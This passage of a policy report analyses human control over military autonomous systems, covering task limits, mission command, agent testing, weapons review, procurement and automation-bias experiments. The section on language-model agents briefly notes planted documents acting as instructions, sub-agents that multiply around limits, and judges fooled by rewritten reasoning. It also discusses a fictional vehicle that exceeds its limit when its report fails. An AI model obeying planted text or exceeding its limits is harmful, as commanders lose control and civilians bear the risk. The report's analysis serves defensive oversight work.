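Devitt acknowledges that medical directives have a poor record, which is a weakness in her model. People's conditions change in ways that the documents did not anticipate. She answers that a machine, unlike a patient, can't change its mind, and that designers can restrict it to functions they can plan for. This only partly answers the objection, because the battlefield will change even if the machine doesn't, and a machine that can't deviate from its plan then makes the problem worse. Directives seem best suited to short missions in places with few civilians,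 which is also where the Harpy's two-hour limit makes sense.

### Whose reasons the machine follows

Setting limits in advance raises the philosophical problem of whether the result still counts as a person's decision, which can't be settled with numbers. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control, now known as "tracking" and "tracing".

*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. If the facts change so that a reasonable commander would no longer want to fire, the gun should not fire. The airfield gun does this in part. Its target profile includes "heading for the airfield", so it stops treating a drone as a target once the drone turns away. But if a teenager's drone drifts towards the runway, a person might see the teenager and hold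 fire. The gun has no sensor reading for "teenager", so it would shoot, and wreckage could fall on the people below.

*Tracing* requires that someone can trace the outcome to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understood what the system could do and accepted responsibility for it. If the air defence commander signed the task description without knowing that the gun can mistake geese for drones, the commander does not meet this condition. An engineer who knew about the geese could still meet it, and the fault may then be that the engineer told nobody.

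Task limits let people build their reasons into an armed machine beforehand, but only the reasons that its sensors can register. For the rest, either a person on the spot has to apply them or the gun has to be kept out of places where they are likely to matter.

Tracing also explains why researchers follow control through a system's whole life. Boardman and McNeish describe a cycle that runs from law and policy through design, testing, training and mission planning to use and debriefing. Each stage must be repeated when conditions change, such as when engineers retrain the software or the base moves the gun to a coast with more birds. Boardman and McNeish add that control over individual systems can be lost when the systems work together. Two airfield guns, each limited to three engagements, can make six mistakes between them, and one gun's shells may appear on the other's radar.

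The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) turns this approach into a toolkit. Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark published it in collaboration with SIPRI, after consulting 49 people from technical, military, legal and political fields. The toolkit grew out of *Map of Practices* (Nadibaidze and Bode, 2025), a survey of practice whose first theme is that AI should not replace human decisions, especially on the use of force.

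The toolkit uses the term "human agency" rather than "control", and defines it as people's ability to understand a system and reasonably foresee its effects, decide on suitable action in time, and act in a way that can affect the system's use. Its main advice on limits is to set them early. The airfield example supports this, since an operator can tighten an area limit in seconds but can do nothing about a radar that detects drones too late.

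### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that armies should command intelligent machines as they command soldiers, rather than try to control them. In their view, "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They see little sense in buying an autonomous system and then restricting it until its autonomy is useless. They also argue that enemies will jam any link that constant supervision depends on, and that a force that waits for human approval will lose to one that does not.

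Hepworth and colleagues propose an alternative, mission command, which has Prussian roots and which NATO has adopted as its general philosophy. A commander states the purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to get there. Their proposal is to give the machine an intention and let it use its initiative. Devitt had used the phrase "meaningful human command" before, but her directives spell out permitted actions in detail.

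They illustrate this with a fictional story. A robot vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital along a partly covered track. The commander orders it to put concealment before speed, and to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. When the vehicle raises too much dust, it slows down, which adds 2–3%, and it only informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only acceptable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends the commander a message, which fails, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour while it is under way and approves.

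Most people would probably want the vehicle to make the detour, because it is harmless and its purpose is to save a life. The same logic is more dangerous when applied to the airfield gun. The gun has used its three engagements, the link is down, and a fourth object approaches. The commander intended to protect the aircraft, so a gun that puts intention above limits will fire, and then perhaps fire at a fifth and a sixth object, though all of them may be geese. The limit would fail exactly when nobody can check the gun's decisions.

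The order in the story was also incomplete, because it required the vehicle to report but didn't cover what to do if the report failed to arrive. If the order had included a sentence such as "if you cannot reach me, you may add up to 10%", the vehicle would have stayed within its limits and the soldier would have reached the hospital just as quickly. The example is therefore at least as good an argument for better task descriptions as it is for command.

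A more basic difficulty is that mission command depends on mutual trust, which Hepworth and colleagues accept does not apply to machines. A lieutenant who exceeds an order shares the commander's training, can explain the decision and may face a court martial for it, whereas a machine has only the constraints and preferences its designers gave it. Hepworth and colleagues say their approach shapes how a machine decides and does not try to predict its actions, which may be impossible. This is hard to reconcile with the TNO patterns, which make sufficiently predictable behaviour a condition of meaningful control, although Hussein Abbass is an author of both papers.

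A person can't approve every turn a vehicle makes, and some chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment. A sensible compromise is to sort the limits into two groups. In an emergency, the machine could exceed limits on routes, speeds and delays by a stated margin. It should need a person's approval to exceed limits on what it may attack, where, when and how often. An army could then use mission command for evacuation vehicles and still limit an airfield gun to three engagements.

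### Why language-model agents are harder to limit

Limits work fairly well for the gun because it measures a few physical quantities and has only two important options, to fire or not. An agent built on a language model, by contrast, receives a goal in ordinary words and chooses its own steps, which may include searching databases, running programs and sending messages.

Suppose an intelligence officer asks such an agent to find places from which the enemy might launch drones at the airfield. The officer could try to fill in the same eight fields. The purpose and the time window are easy to specify, but the object class is harder because "possible launch site" has no sensor thresholds and could include any farmyard. An area limit can restrict which places the agent proposes, but the agent may still rely on documents about places outside that area. The condition "ask if you are unsure" depends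 on the agent's estimate of its own certainty, which may be wrong.

Van Diggelen and colleagues call this control by goal, and the officer needs to understand how the agent turns goals into actions. That is difficult when the agent's possible inputs are texts. Engineers can test a gun at every speed in steps of 1 m/s, but no one can list every document an agent might read. An enemy could also plant a document with text that the agent treats as an instruction.

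Agents can also pass work to other agents. Hepworth and colleagues envisage a machine that splits its mission into parts and delegates them to other machines. A limit of 200 database searches does little to restrict an agent that can start ten more agents with 200 searches each, so limits have to cover the whole group.

The field for who may change the limits raises a problem, because the system's supplier may also be able to change them. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, list ways a supplier can alter what a military system does without giving an order, such as building in refusals, updating the model or withdrawing it. An update could change which farmyards the agent flags as suspicious even though the officer's instructions stay the same. The paper is conceptual and does not test its claims, but the risk is plausible. Some of its remedies are ordinary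 good practice, such as ensuring that armed forces can lock the version they use, return to an earlier one and switch suppliers.

Wei and Shu also want to keep the most important limits outside the model. The agent would produce proposals in a fixed format, separate software under government control would check them, and only authorised people could turn them into action. For the launch-site search, that software could let the agent read two image archives and write to a draft list, but block it from redirecting a surveillance drone or editing the target list. These limits are about as exact as the gun's because they apply to actions that a computer can count and block.

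Limits on an agent's actions do not limit what it recommends. An agent that can only write to a draft target list can still put a civilian farm at the top, with a persuasive explanation, and leave the officer only a few minutes to find the mistake. The AutoPractices toolkit predicts that agentic AI will require changes to some of its practices.

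## Testing, legal review and purchase conditions

Limits on a system's task are only useful if the system stays within them. Before anyone uses it, testers have to check that it does, lawyers have to decide whether its use would be legal, and buyers have to make sure the supplier delivers what it promised. The lawyers need the test results, and the testers may not get the access they need unless the buyer wrote it into the contract.

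### From a claim to a test

Testers start with a claim that a test could prove wrong. For the invented airfield gun, one such claim is that, in the conditions it was designed for, it will fire without approval in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters with light aircraft. A claim such as "the gun is reliable" is too vague to test.

Next, testers sample conditions from the whole operational design domain, including the heaviest rain and strongest wind it allows. They can't test everything. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes three established ways to save effort. Testers can group inputs that should produce the same behaviour and try a few from each group, concentrate on the boundaries between groups, or cover combinations of only a few factors at a time. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, but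 with the last method, six well-chosen tests are enough to include every possible pair of settings. Those tests may still miss a fault that appears only when three conditions occur together.

Testers would check the limits by flying drones with wingspans of 2.9 and 3.1 metres, sending one at a minute past midnight, when the gun's permission has expired, and presenting a fourth target after the three permitted engagements. Some tests should take place outside the domain, such as in snow, to see whether the gun detects this and holds fire.

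The stop and fallback functions need their own tests. Testers should use the veto at every stage of an engagement and measure the delay, because a gun with the Goalkeeper's rate of fire shoots another 35 rounds in half a second. They should also cut the operator's cable during search, classification and firing, and leave a request for approval unanswered to confirm that the gun doesn't shoot.

Testers repeat the earlier tests after each software change, because an update that makes the gun better at recognising geese could make it worse at recognising light aircraft.

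### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose the gun fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. At 20 flights a day, that takes 150 days. If the gun fails once, they need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further failure.

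A supplier has to do much better than the claim to be confident of passing. A gun that fails once in 3,000 encounters comfortably meets the claim, but has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. For a 95% chance, it would have to fail only about once in 58,000 encounters.

The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions that testers sampled. If they divide 3,000 flights equally among the eight combinations of day or night, dry or wet, and jammed or clear, each combination gets 375. With no failures, the bound for wet nights with jamming is 3/375, or 1 in 125. Showing 1 in 1,000 for every combination takes 24,000 flights without a failure.

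The trials are also not independent if the same aircraft flies the same route 3,000 times. Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical, but the result applies to a simulated radar, and engineers need real flights to check the simulator. An enemy who deliberately tests the limits of the operating domain will find rare failures more often than the testers did.

Wei and Shu's advice to keep the most important limits outside the model therefore suits the gun too. Engineers can inspect the few lines of code that count to three and then block the gun, but they can't inspect an image classifier in the same way, so they have to rely on trials.

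### Testing agents for command and control

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues examined how much confidence current test methods can justify in such systems. They screened 26 documents, mostly from the US, the UK or NATO, extracted 240 testing practices and interviewed a dozen experts.

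The practices rest on eight assumptions, such as that testers can specify the inputs in advance and that the system stays the same until someone declares a change. Richard and colleagues argue that all eight hold less well for agents. The case for trusting a system needs a claim, evidence and an argument that connects them, and they think that for agents the argument fails. Even a well-run test can provide little evidence about the agent in use, because that agent may behave differently from the one tested.

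In one of their scenarios, an agent recommends where to send military units. It proposes moving a maintenance unit and, separately, moving the unit that protects the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both are reassignments, so a tester who puts them in one group and samples only the first would miss the dangerous one.

In another, an agent maintains a picture of the sea around a group of warships. It keeps its inferences from one watch to the next, and the officer taking over can't tell them from observations. Its behaviour may change while its software version stays the same, so nothing triggers a retest. Memory also makes the 3/*n* rule less reliable, since each trial can affect the next. Testers could erase the memory before every trial, but they would then be testing an agent without the experience that the real one accumulates.

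Groups of agents are even harder to test. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, but less than 3% of the time when attacking either model alone.

Their first remedy is to make narrower claims. They want testers to specify a "bounded mission envelope", which sets out the system's role (such as advising or planning), the context, the assumptions and the acceptable behaviour. For the agent that looks for drone launch sites, the envelope might let it suggest places for analysts to examine, but not rank them as targets.

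The method comes from automated driving, where developers list the competencies, such as giving way to pedestrians, that a car must demonstrate within its operational design domain. They then derive test scenarios from the domain and measure how much of it the scenarios cover. This is useful for agents because nobody can list everything an agent might do, but testers can measure how much of the declared envelope their tests cover.

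Richard and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not transfer well. Developers of self-driving cars can state weather, road types and speeds in advance, but a battlefield is contested and hard to describe this way. Rain doesn't change in response to the car, whereas an enemy who learns that an agent trusts a certain kind of report can forge such reports. The agent may then be outside its tested conditions without anyone noticing. An envelope seems most dependable for the things its own side controls, such as which databases the agent may read and which actions it may take. It is much less reliable as a description of what the enemy will do.

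They also recommend judging the steps an agent takes as well as its final answer, and blocking forbidden actions before they happen. Using another AI model as the judge is risky. In research they cite, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised such judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%.

Some of the testing would continue after deployment. Operators could keep a frozen copy of the approved agent and give it a sample of the inputs that the working agent receives. If the two began to behave differently, the working agent would need new approval. Test evidence would also have an expiry date, and a named person would be responsible for what remained uncertain. These arrangements suit agents better than a single approval, though nobody yet knows how much divergence is too much.

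The study infers the problems from descriptions of agents and test methods, without testing an agent, and classified programmes may already have solved some of them. Many of the remedies come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control. The study also doesn't examine whether operators can supervise such a system, which requires experiments with people.

### What a weapons review asks

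The review that Article 36 requires starts as early as the study of a new weapon, and must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances", so a weapon can be legal in one setting and illegal in another. For the airfield gun, a reviewer would ask whether it can distinguish attack drones from civilian aircraft, and in which conditions. The reviewer might approve it for a closed military airfield but not for one that shares its runway with an airline. The task description should state that limit, because the people who use the gun may otherwise never learn of it.

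All EU member states, Britain and Norway are parties to the protocol and have this duty. Only some, including Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom, have publicly described a standing procedure. States rarely publish their reviews, so outsiders can't tell how strict they are. The United States is not a party, but reviews new weapons under its own policy.

Governments are still working out how to review autonomous weapons. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) summarises an April 2024 meeting in Sydney of experts from eight states, including Norway. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) covers a further meeting in Geneva in March 2025.

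The treaty's wording is part of the difficulty. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI study, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) point out that the treaty defines neither "new" nor "weapons, means and methods of warfare". Software that only recommends targets may therefore escape review. It is also unclear when an updated system becomes new. If engineers retrain the airfield gun's classifier every month, each change may look too small to need legal review, but after a year the gun may select targets quite differently.

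The first review could state which changes require another. American medical regulators already do something similar by letting manufacturers obtain advance approval for a limited range of modifications, which Richard and colleagues mention as a model for testing. For the gun, lawyers could allow updates that improve its resistance to jamming but require a new review if engineers changed its target profile or if its error rate for light aircraft rose above an agreed figure. The error-rate condition matters because an update can unintentionally change how the gun treats aircraft.

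### What buyers can demand

Goussac and Boulanin argue that buying is the stage at which principles can become specific obligations. They want buyers to ask whether the AI is needed at all, keep an independent ability to test suppliers' claims, and make clear who is responsible for each decision. Their study draws on public documents, interviews and a closed workshop, and Canada's defence department and the Dutch defence ministry paid for it.

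The contract determines what a supplier must deliver and prove. The requirements in this table follow the study and the American policy it describes, and the examples apply them to the airfield gun.

| Demand | Possible clause for the airfield gun |
|---|---|
| Measurable performance | Fires without approval in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters with light aircraft, in stated weather |
| Independent testing | Government testers can run their own trials on the version they will receive |
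| Documents for the legal review | The supplier discloses known weaknesses, such as mistaking geese for drones |
| Reassessment as the system changes | No update goes live before the agreed retests |
| Remedy | The supplier must correct a gun that can't operate within the agreed limits |
| Monitoring | The gun records its engagements, and the buyer owns the records |

Goussac and Boulanin also want governments to publish such expectations, including acceptable error rates and test protocols, so that suppliers can design for them from the start. This would help small companies that have never sold to an army. Some figures, such as detection thresholds, would have to stay secret.

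Independent testing is the most important of these demands, because a buyer can't verify that a system is reliable from the supplier's assurance alone. But testing is expensive, and armed forces are already short of people who understand AI, a shortage that proposed cuts to the Pentagon's test office could worsen. In November 2025 Britain began a pilot called the AI Model Arena. Built with the company Advai, it compares AI models using the defence ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. These benchmarks can help the ministry choose a model, but it still has to test that model inside the actual weapon.

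### Where faster purchasing weakens checks

Traditional purchasing is too slow for software. The F-35 fighter went from concept in the mid-1990s to first deliveries in 2011, while AI companies' product cycles last weeks or months. Goussac and Boulanin examine how three countries have tried to speed up purchasing.

Ukraine has gone furthest, letting military units buy directly from an online market that offers more than 1,000 products and is run by Brave1, a state programme. The products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review first, but little is public about how it works. The digital ministry has said it doesn't intend to propose rules for AI in defence. A country under invasion has good reason to accept more risk, because delays also lead to deaths, but this argument is much weaker for a country at peace that copies the market.

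The Pentagon's Replicator programme, announced in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, using agreements that avoid the usual purchasing regulations. Officials said the department's directive on autonomous weapons still applied, but Goussac and Boulanin found no public explanation of how the directive's tests and approvals would fit the shorter schedule. A test of 3,000 flights, at 20 per working day, would take about seven months and cover only one version of the software.

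Since 2024 Britain has limited equipment programmes to five years and digital ones to three. Its new procurement model delivers a minimum usable version quickly and improves it in service. It adds expert checks at the start of a programme, but includes no explanation of how the defence ministry's commitments on responsible AI apply to purchases. The early checks can't cover features that engineers add later, so someone needs the authority to refuse each new version.

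The evidence is mostly a lack of public information, so it does not show that faster purchasing has put an unsafe system into service. Better checks may exist that have not been made public. Goussac and Boulanin also see an opportunity in the reforms, because regular contact with suppliers lets officials ask whether they need a product before they order it. The same contact could let suppliers persuade the armed forces that they need the products on offer.

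### Certification

Allies could avoid repeating some of this work if they trusted one another's tests. In 2023 NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began developing a certification standard, which it planned to finish by the end of 2024. The standard was meant to turn the alliance's principles, particularly governability, traceability and reliability, into concrete checks.

A shared standard would help smaller European countries that can't afford large test teams. But a certificate covers only the conditions and software that were tested. If the Dutch certified the airfield gun in their own climate and Norway bought it for the Arctic, the Norwegians would still have to test it in snow and check that they had received the same software.

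## Experiments on people who supervise machines

Testers can show that the airfield gun's veto button works, but it takes experiments with people to show whether an operator will press it at the right moment. Most recent experiments are closer to using a decision-support system than to supervising an automatic gun, because the participant identifies something, receives advice and then makes the final choice.

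### How often people follow wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including France, Sweden and the United Kingdom, to identify partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could change their answer.

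They changed it 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

A changed answer is not necessarily a mistake, though, because people who can hardly tell the aircraft apart have good reason to listen to an adviser. With no time limit, the average participant got only 2.65 of five practice aircraft right, and guessing would have given 2.5. The 23% also includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant. Random advice contradicts a person about half the time, so if almost nobody switched after hearing agreement, participants changed their answer in roughly 46% of disagreements.

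For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians who had taken the earlier survey in 2022, were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the civilians in 18.2%.

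The researchers think military education may explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it. Their statistical model gives some reason to doubt this explanation, since a person's background in AI had no significant effect once the model accounted for attending West Point. The cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77% of practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the civilians. The model adjusts for this, but future officers may take aircraft identification more seriously than people filling in an online survey. The cadets also took part three years after the civilians, when far more people had used AI.

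Two experiments with simulated drone strikes, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), produced much higher figures. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each place as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could then change their answer and decide whether to fire a missile.

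When the robot disagreed, the 135 participants in the first experiment reversed 58.3% of their identifications, and the 423 in the second reversed 67.3%. Accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. The researchers had reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them it was fallible.

Participants never learned whether they had been right, so they had no good way to discover that the robot was guessing. In the first experiment, those who gave way had also been less sure of themselves, rating their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, against 66 for those who stood firm. It is fairly reasonable for someone who is unsure and gets no feedback to defer to a partner that seems competent. But an analyst looking at blurred drone footage may be in the same position, and may not find out for days whether the software was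 right.

Neither experiment used a military sample or compared the robot with a human adviser. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) compared AI guidance with human guidance in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, using 295 people recruited online. Participants judged whether 80 faces were real or synthetic, and the guidance was wrong for half of the faces. The task was civilian, though some of the researchers work at the British defence ministry's research laboratory.

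Participants agreed with wrong guidance on 17.3 of 40 faces on average. In an earlier study, people who judged such faces without guidance were right 67% of the time, so participants would have misjudged about 13 of the 40 without any guidance. The wrong guidance therefore added about four mistakes, and correct guidance prevented about as many. Overall accuracy was 66%, practically the same as without guidance.

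Attributing the guidance to an AI rather than to people made no significant difference. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be an ordinary willingness to take advice. Horowitz and Kahn's results are mixed. Their participants switched answers most often when the advice came from a human analyst with extensive training, but when the adviser was still in training, they were more likely to follow an AI than a human.

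### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. An operator who distrusts the airfield gun may veto a shot at a real attack drone. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the USS Vincennes, who, they say, rejected a correct identification by the ship's combat system before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

The researchers report that the civilians rejected correct AI advice in 45.1% of trials and the cadets in 44.4%, with no significant difference between the groups. These figures overstate distrust, probably because they include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. The AI was right in only about half of the trials, so the figures would otherwise mean that participants rejected nearly all of its correct advice. The researchers accept that their measure cannot separate distrust from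 confidence in one's first answer.

Pearson and colleagues report a more modest figure. Their participants went against correct guidance on about 10 of 40 faces, compared with the 13 or so that people would have got wrong without it. Wrong guidance added only four mistakes, so under-trust caused more mistakes than over-trust did. But half the guidance was wrong and participants couldn't tell which half, so this doesn't mean they should have trusted it more.

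### Short deadlines and reliable machines

Time pressure has become an important question because of reports from Gaza, some of them disputed, that officers reviewed targets in seconds. The experiments provide only a partial answer. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, participants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer in response to AI advice. But these rounds had both less time and worse images, and they always came last, so the effect of time alone is unknown.

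*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted pathology, examined time pressure. Automation bias did not become more frequent under pressure, but its effects seemed to become more severe. Participants also appeared to lose less accuracy under pressure when they had AI assistance. A short deadline is therefore a reason both to want help from software and to worry about its mistakes. These results may not carry over to military decisions, because pathologists are medically trained and do not face an enemy. It also isn't obvious what a "more severe" error would mean for a yes-or-no decision about a target.

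Reliability may matter more than time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. In the aircraft, drone and face experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. The operator of an airfield gun that is wrong once in 50 look-alikes gets far less practice at disagreeing, and so could accept wrong advice more often than people did in the laboratory.

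The order of a list can also influence people. Pearson and colleagues describe earlier findings on fingerprint examiners, whose software ranks possible matches. The examiners tended to accept too many false matches at the top of the list and miss true ones further down. If officers treat a ranked list of targets similarly, a farm ranked first is in more danger than the same farm ranked tenth, even if the evidence is the same.

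### How many machines one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can manage at once. A simple estimate is:

N = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person then spends attending to it. Waiting time covers delays, such as the seconds a person needs to notice a request and remember what the machine was doing.

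Suppose each machine runs for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. With no waiting, the person can attend to four others while the first one runs, so N is 5. If there are also 15 seconds of waiting per machine, each one takes up 30 seconds of the person's time and N falls to 3.

Older experiments found roughly similar numbers. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a simulated search task in which the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight. In *Plan or not* (2014), a search-and-rescue experiment, fan-out was 1.66 with a robot that could not plan and 2.30 with one that could, because the planning robot needed less of the person's time.

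Later field trials involved far more vehicles. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) examines exercises at US Army urban training sites, run for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) reports that the team's final fleet had 139 drones and 44 ground robots, although its system was meant to let one operator deploy and monitor up to 250 vehicles.

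Adams's answer is yes. IEEE Spectrum reports that in one difficult multi-day exercise, the people in charge were overloaded only 3% of the time. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Adams as saying that their estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but for a few minutes at a time, and that they still completed the missions.

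The swarm commander had quite limited decisions to make. Adams explains in an account from Oregon State University that the commander chose a "play", a prepared manoeuvre for the vehicles, and could make minor adjustments to it. She compares the role to that of a quarterback in American football. Nobody steered individual vehicles, and Adams says one person could not steer so many.

The result is consistent with the formula if N counts groups instead of vehicles. A commander who directs 100 vehicles in five groups of 20 supervises only five things. Giving each vehicle 15 seconds of individual attention would take 25 minutes, so each would have to operate unsupervised for almost all of that time.

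If all 100 vehicles proposed a target at once and one person took 15 seconds to check each, the last vehicle would wait 25 minutes for an answer. A force that wants one person to command 100 armed drones will therefore be tempted to have that person approve the play and leave the individual targets to the drones. The trials measured workload and mission success, and did not show that a commander could spot one wrong target among a hundred.

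A low average workload also does not guarantee control at the worst moment. A mission may be quiet for long periods, and the overloaded 3% may fall in its few crises, when people are most likely to need to intervene. The fan-out formula has the same weakness. It assumes that requests arrive evenly, but an enemy will try to make them arrive together.

The phrase "one person" can also be misleading. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by another team in the DARPA programme, describes five human roles: a commander, an operator, an engineer who looked after the swarm's health, a field operations officer and support staff. The commander planned the mission and changed the plan while the mission was under way, but did not directly command the swarm.

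### Measuring control itself

Workload and obedience to advice are only indirect signs of control. A buyer would mainly want to know whether a team that scores well on TNO's laboratory test of human control would stop more wrong attacks than one that scores badly. This is unclear because TNO's description of the test gives no participants or results.

An earlier NATO team defined the six parts of control, and a NATO research group that included two TNO researchers later drafted requirements for them. Boardman and McNeish expect many of the acceptance tests to put users in live or simulated situations and record how both the users and the system perform. They report no results from such tests and say that developing specific methods needs significant further work. The six parts are still a sensible list of things to measure, but there is no evidence so far that they predict what operators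 do.

A test could start with a simple comparison of how often people accept the machine's output when it is right and when it is wrong:

discrimination = acceptance rate when right − acceptance rate when wrong

Operators can be scored by subtracting how often they accept wrong guidance from how often they accept correct guidance, so accepting everything or vetoing everything scores zero. In Pearson and colleagues' experiment, participants agreed with correct guidance 76% of the time and with wrong guidance 43% of the time, a score of 33 points. People judging the faces without guidance would have scored about 34 (67 − 33). The guidance changed many individual answers but did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

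For the airfield gun, testers could mix friendly drones with simulated attackers and count the operator's vetoes. Suppose the gun would make 0.2 wrong engagements a night and the operator stops half of them. That leaves 0.1, which the commander could also achieve by halving the area. If the operator also vetoes a third of the shots at real attackers, halving the area may be the better choice. Testers could measure the six parts of control in the same trials and check whether operators with more time or a better understanding of the gun score higher.

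### Which remedies worked

The evidence on remedies is much weaker than the evidence that people make these mistakes.

| Remedy | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Military education | West Point cadets and similar civilians | Followed wrong AI advice in 8.3% of cases instead of 18.2%, but the cause is uncertain |
| Stating how well tested the adviser is | Cadets told that an adviser was fully tested or still in testing | Switched 8.5% of the time for the first and 4.6% for the second |
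| Making the robot less human | Humanoid robot and a plain machine with text messages | Reversals fell from 67.9% to 65.1% |
| Making people think first | Experiment on planning healthy meals | Less over-reliance, but no test on targeting |
| Explaining the AI's output | Research in several fields | Mixed, and sometimes harmful |
| Requiring written reasons or a second reviewer | Not tested in these studies | Unknown |

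Training is promising, but a short course might not be enough. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a little background in AI were more likely than people with none to switch their answers after receiving advice. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of consequential switches that corrected a mistake instead of creating one rose with background in AI, from about 50% to nearly 70%. The survey didn't randomly assign people to training, so it can't show that a course would produce the same improvement.

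Labels have a similar problem. The cadets sensibly gave more weight to an adviser described as extensively tested than to the other adviser, while the matched civilians hardly distinguished between them. The researchers had randomised the advice, so the well-tested adviser was no more accurate. Officers will probably trust software more if their army labels it "tested", whether or not the tests covered the conditions they are in.

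A general warning that a machine can be wrong is unlikely to be enough, since the robot in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments gave this warning about itself and most participants still gave way to it. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring time to think before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. Techniques of this kind reduced over-reliance in a meal-planning study they cite, but the researchers did not test either method on decisions to kill.

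A forced delay would suit an officer who has an hour to review a building, but it would be a poor choice for the airfield operator, who has 45 seconds to respond to a slow drone and five seconds to respond to a faster one.

Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026) write in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* that some measures against over-reliance appear to make it worse, by implying that the AI suits the task better than it does. Kahn and colleagues conclude from earlier research that the most effective designs encourage people to check the output independently. They also conclude that explanations, which could help people find a machine's mistakes, can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. A link to the original drone footage may therefore be more useful than a paragraph on why the software flagged a vehicle.

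A second reviewer should help most if they decide without seeing the first reviewer's answer. If two reviewers each miss 40% of wrong targets independently, only 16% will get past both. If the second always agrees with the first, the figure stays at 40%. Pearson and colleagues found that guidance from people influenced participants about as much as guidance from an AI, so simply requiring a second person's approval may achieve little. Two reviewers who look at the same misleading image will also tend to make the same mistake, even if they never speak to each other.

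### What a laboratory leaves out

The participants had little at stake. Pearson and colleagues paid each participant £5 regardless of performance, and the cadets earned a bonus worth 0.1% of their course marks for a survey that took about 12 minutes. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task was not particularly stressful. Real danger might make an officer check more carefully, or make it much harder to disagree with a machine that sounds confident. We can't tell from these experiments which effect is stronger.

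A twelve-minute test is also weak evidence of how someone would perform in the sixth hour of a night watch. The swarm trials were more realistic in this respect, since commanders worked outdoors, often in difficult temperatures and wind, and reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. But the commanders knew they were at training sites.

The advice experiments also leave out errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Kahn and colleagues measured only errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice. An operator on the loop is especially prone to errors of omission, because the gun fires unless the operator intervenes. Participants in the experiments had to choose an answer every time, whereas an operator might watch 200 correct engagements and then suddenly have to stop the next one.

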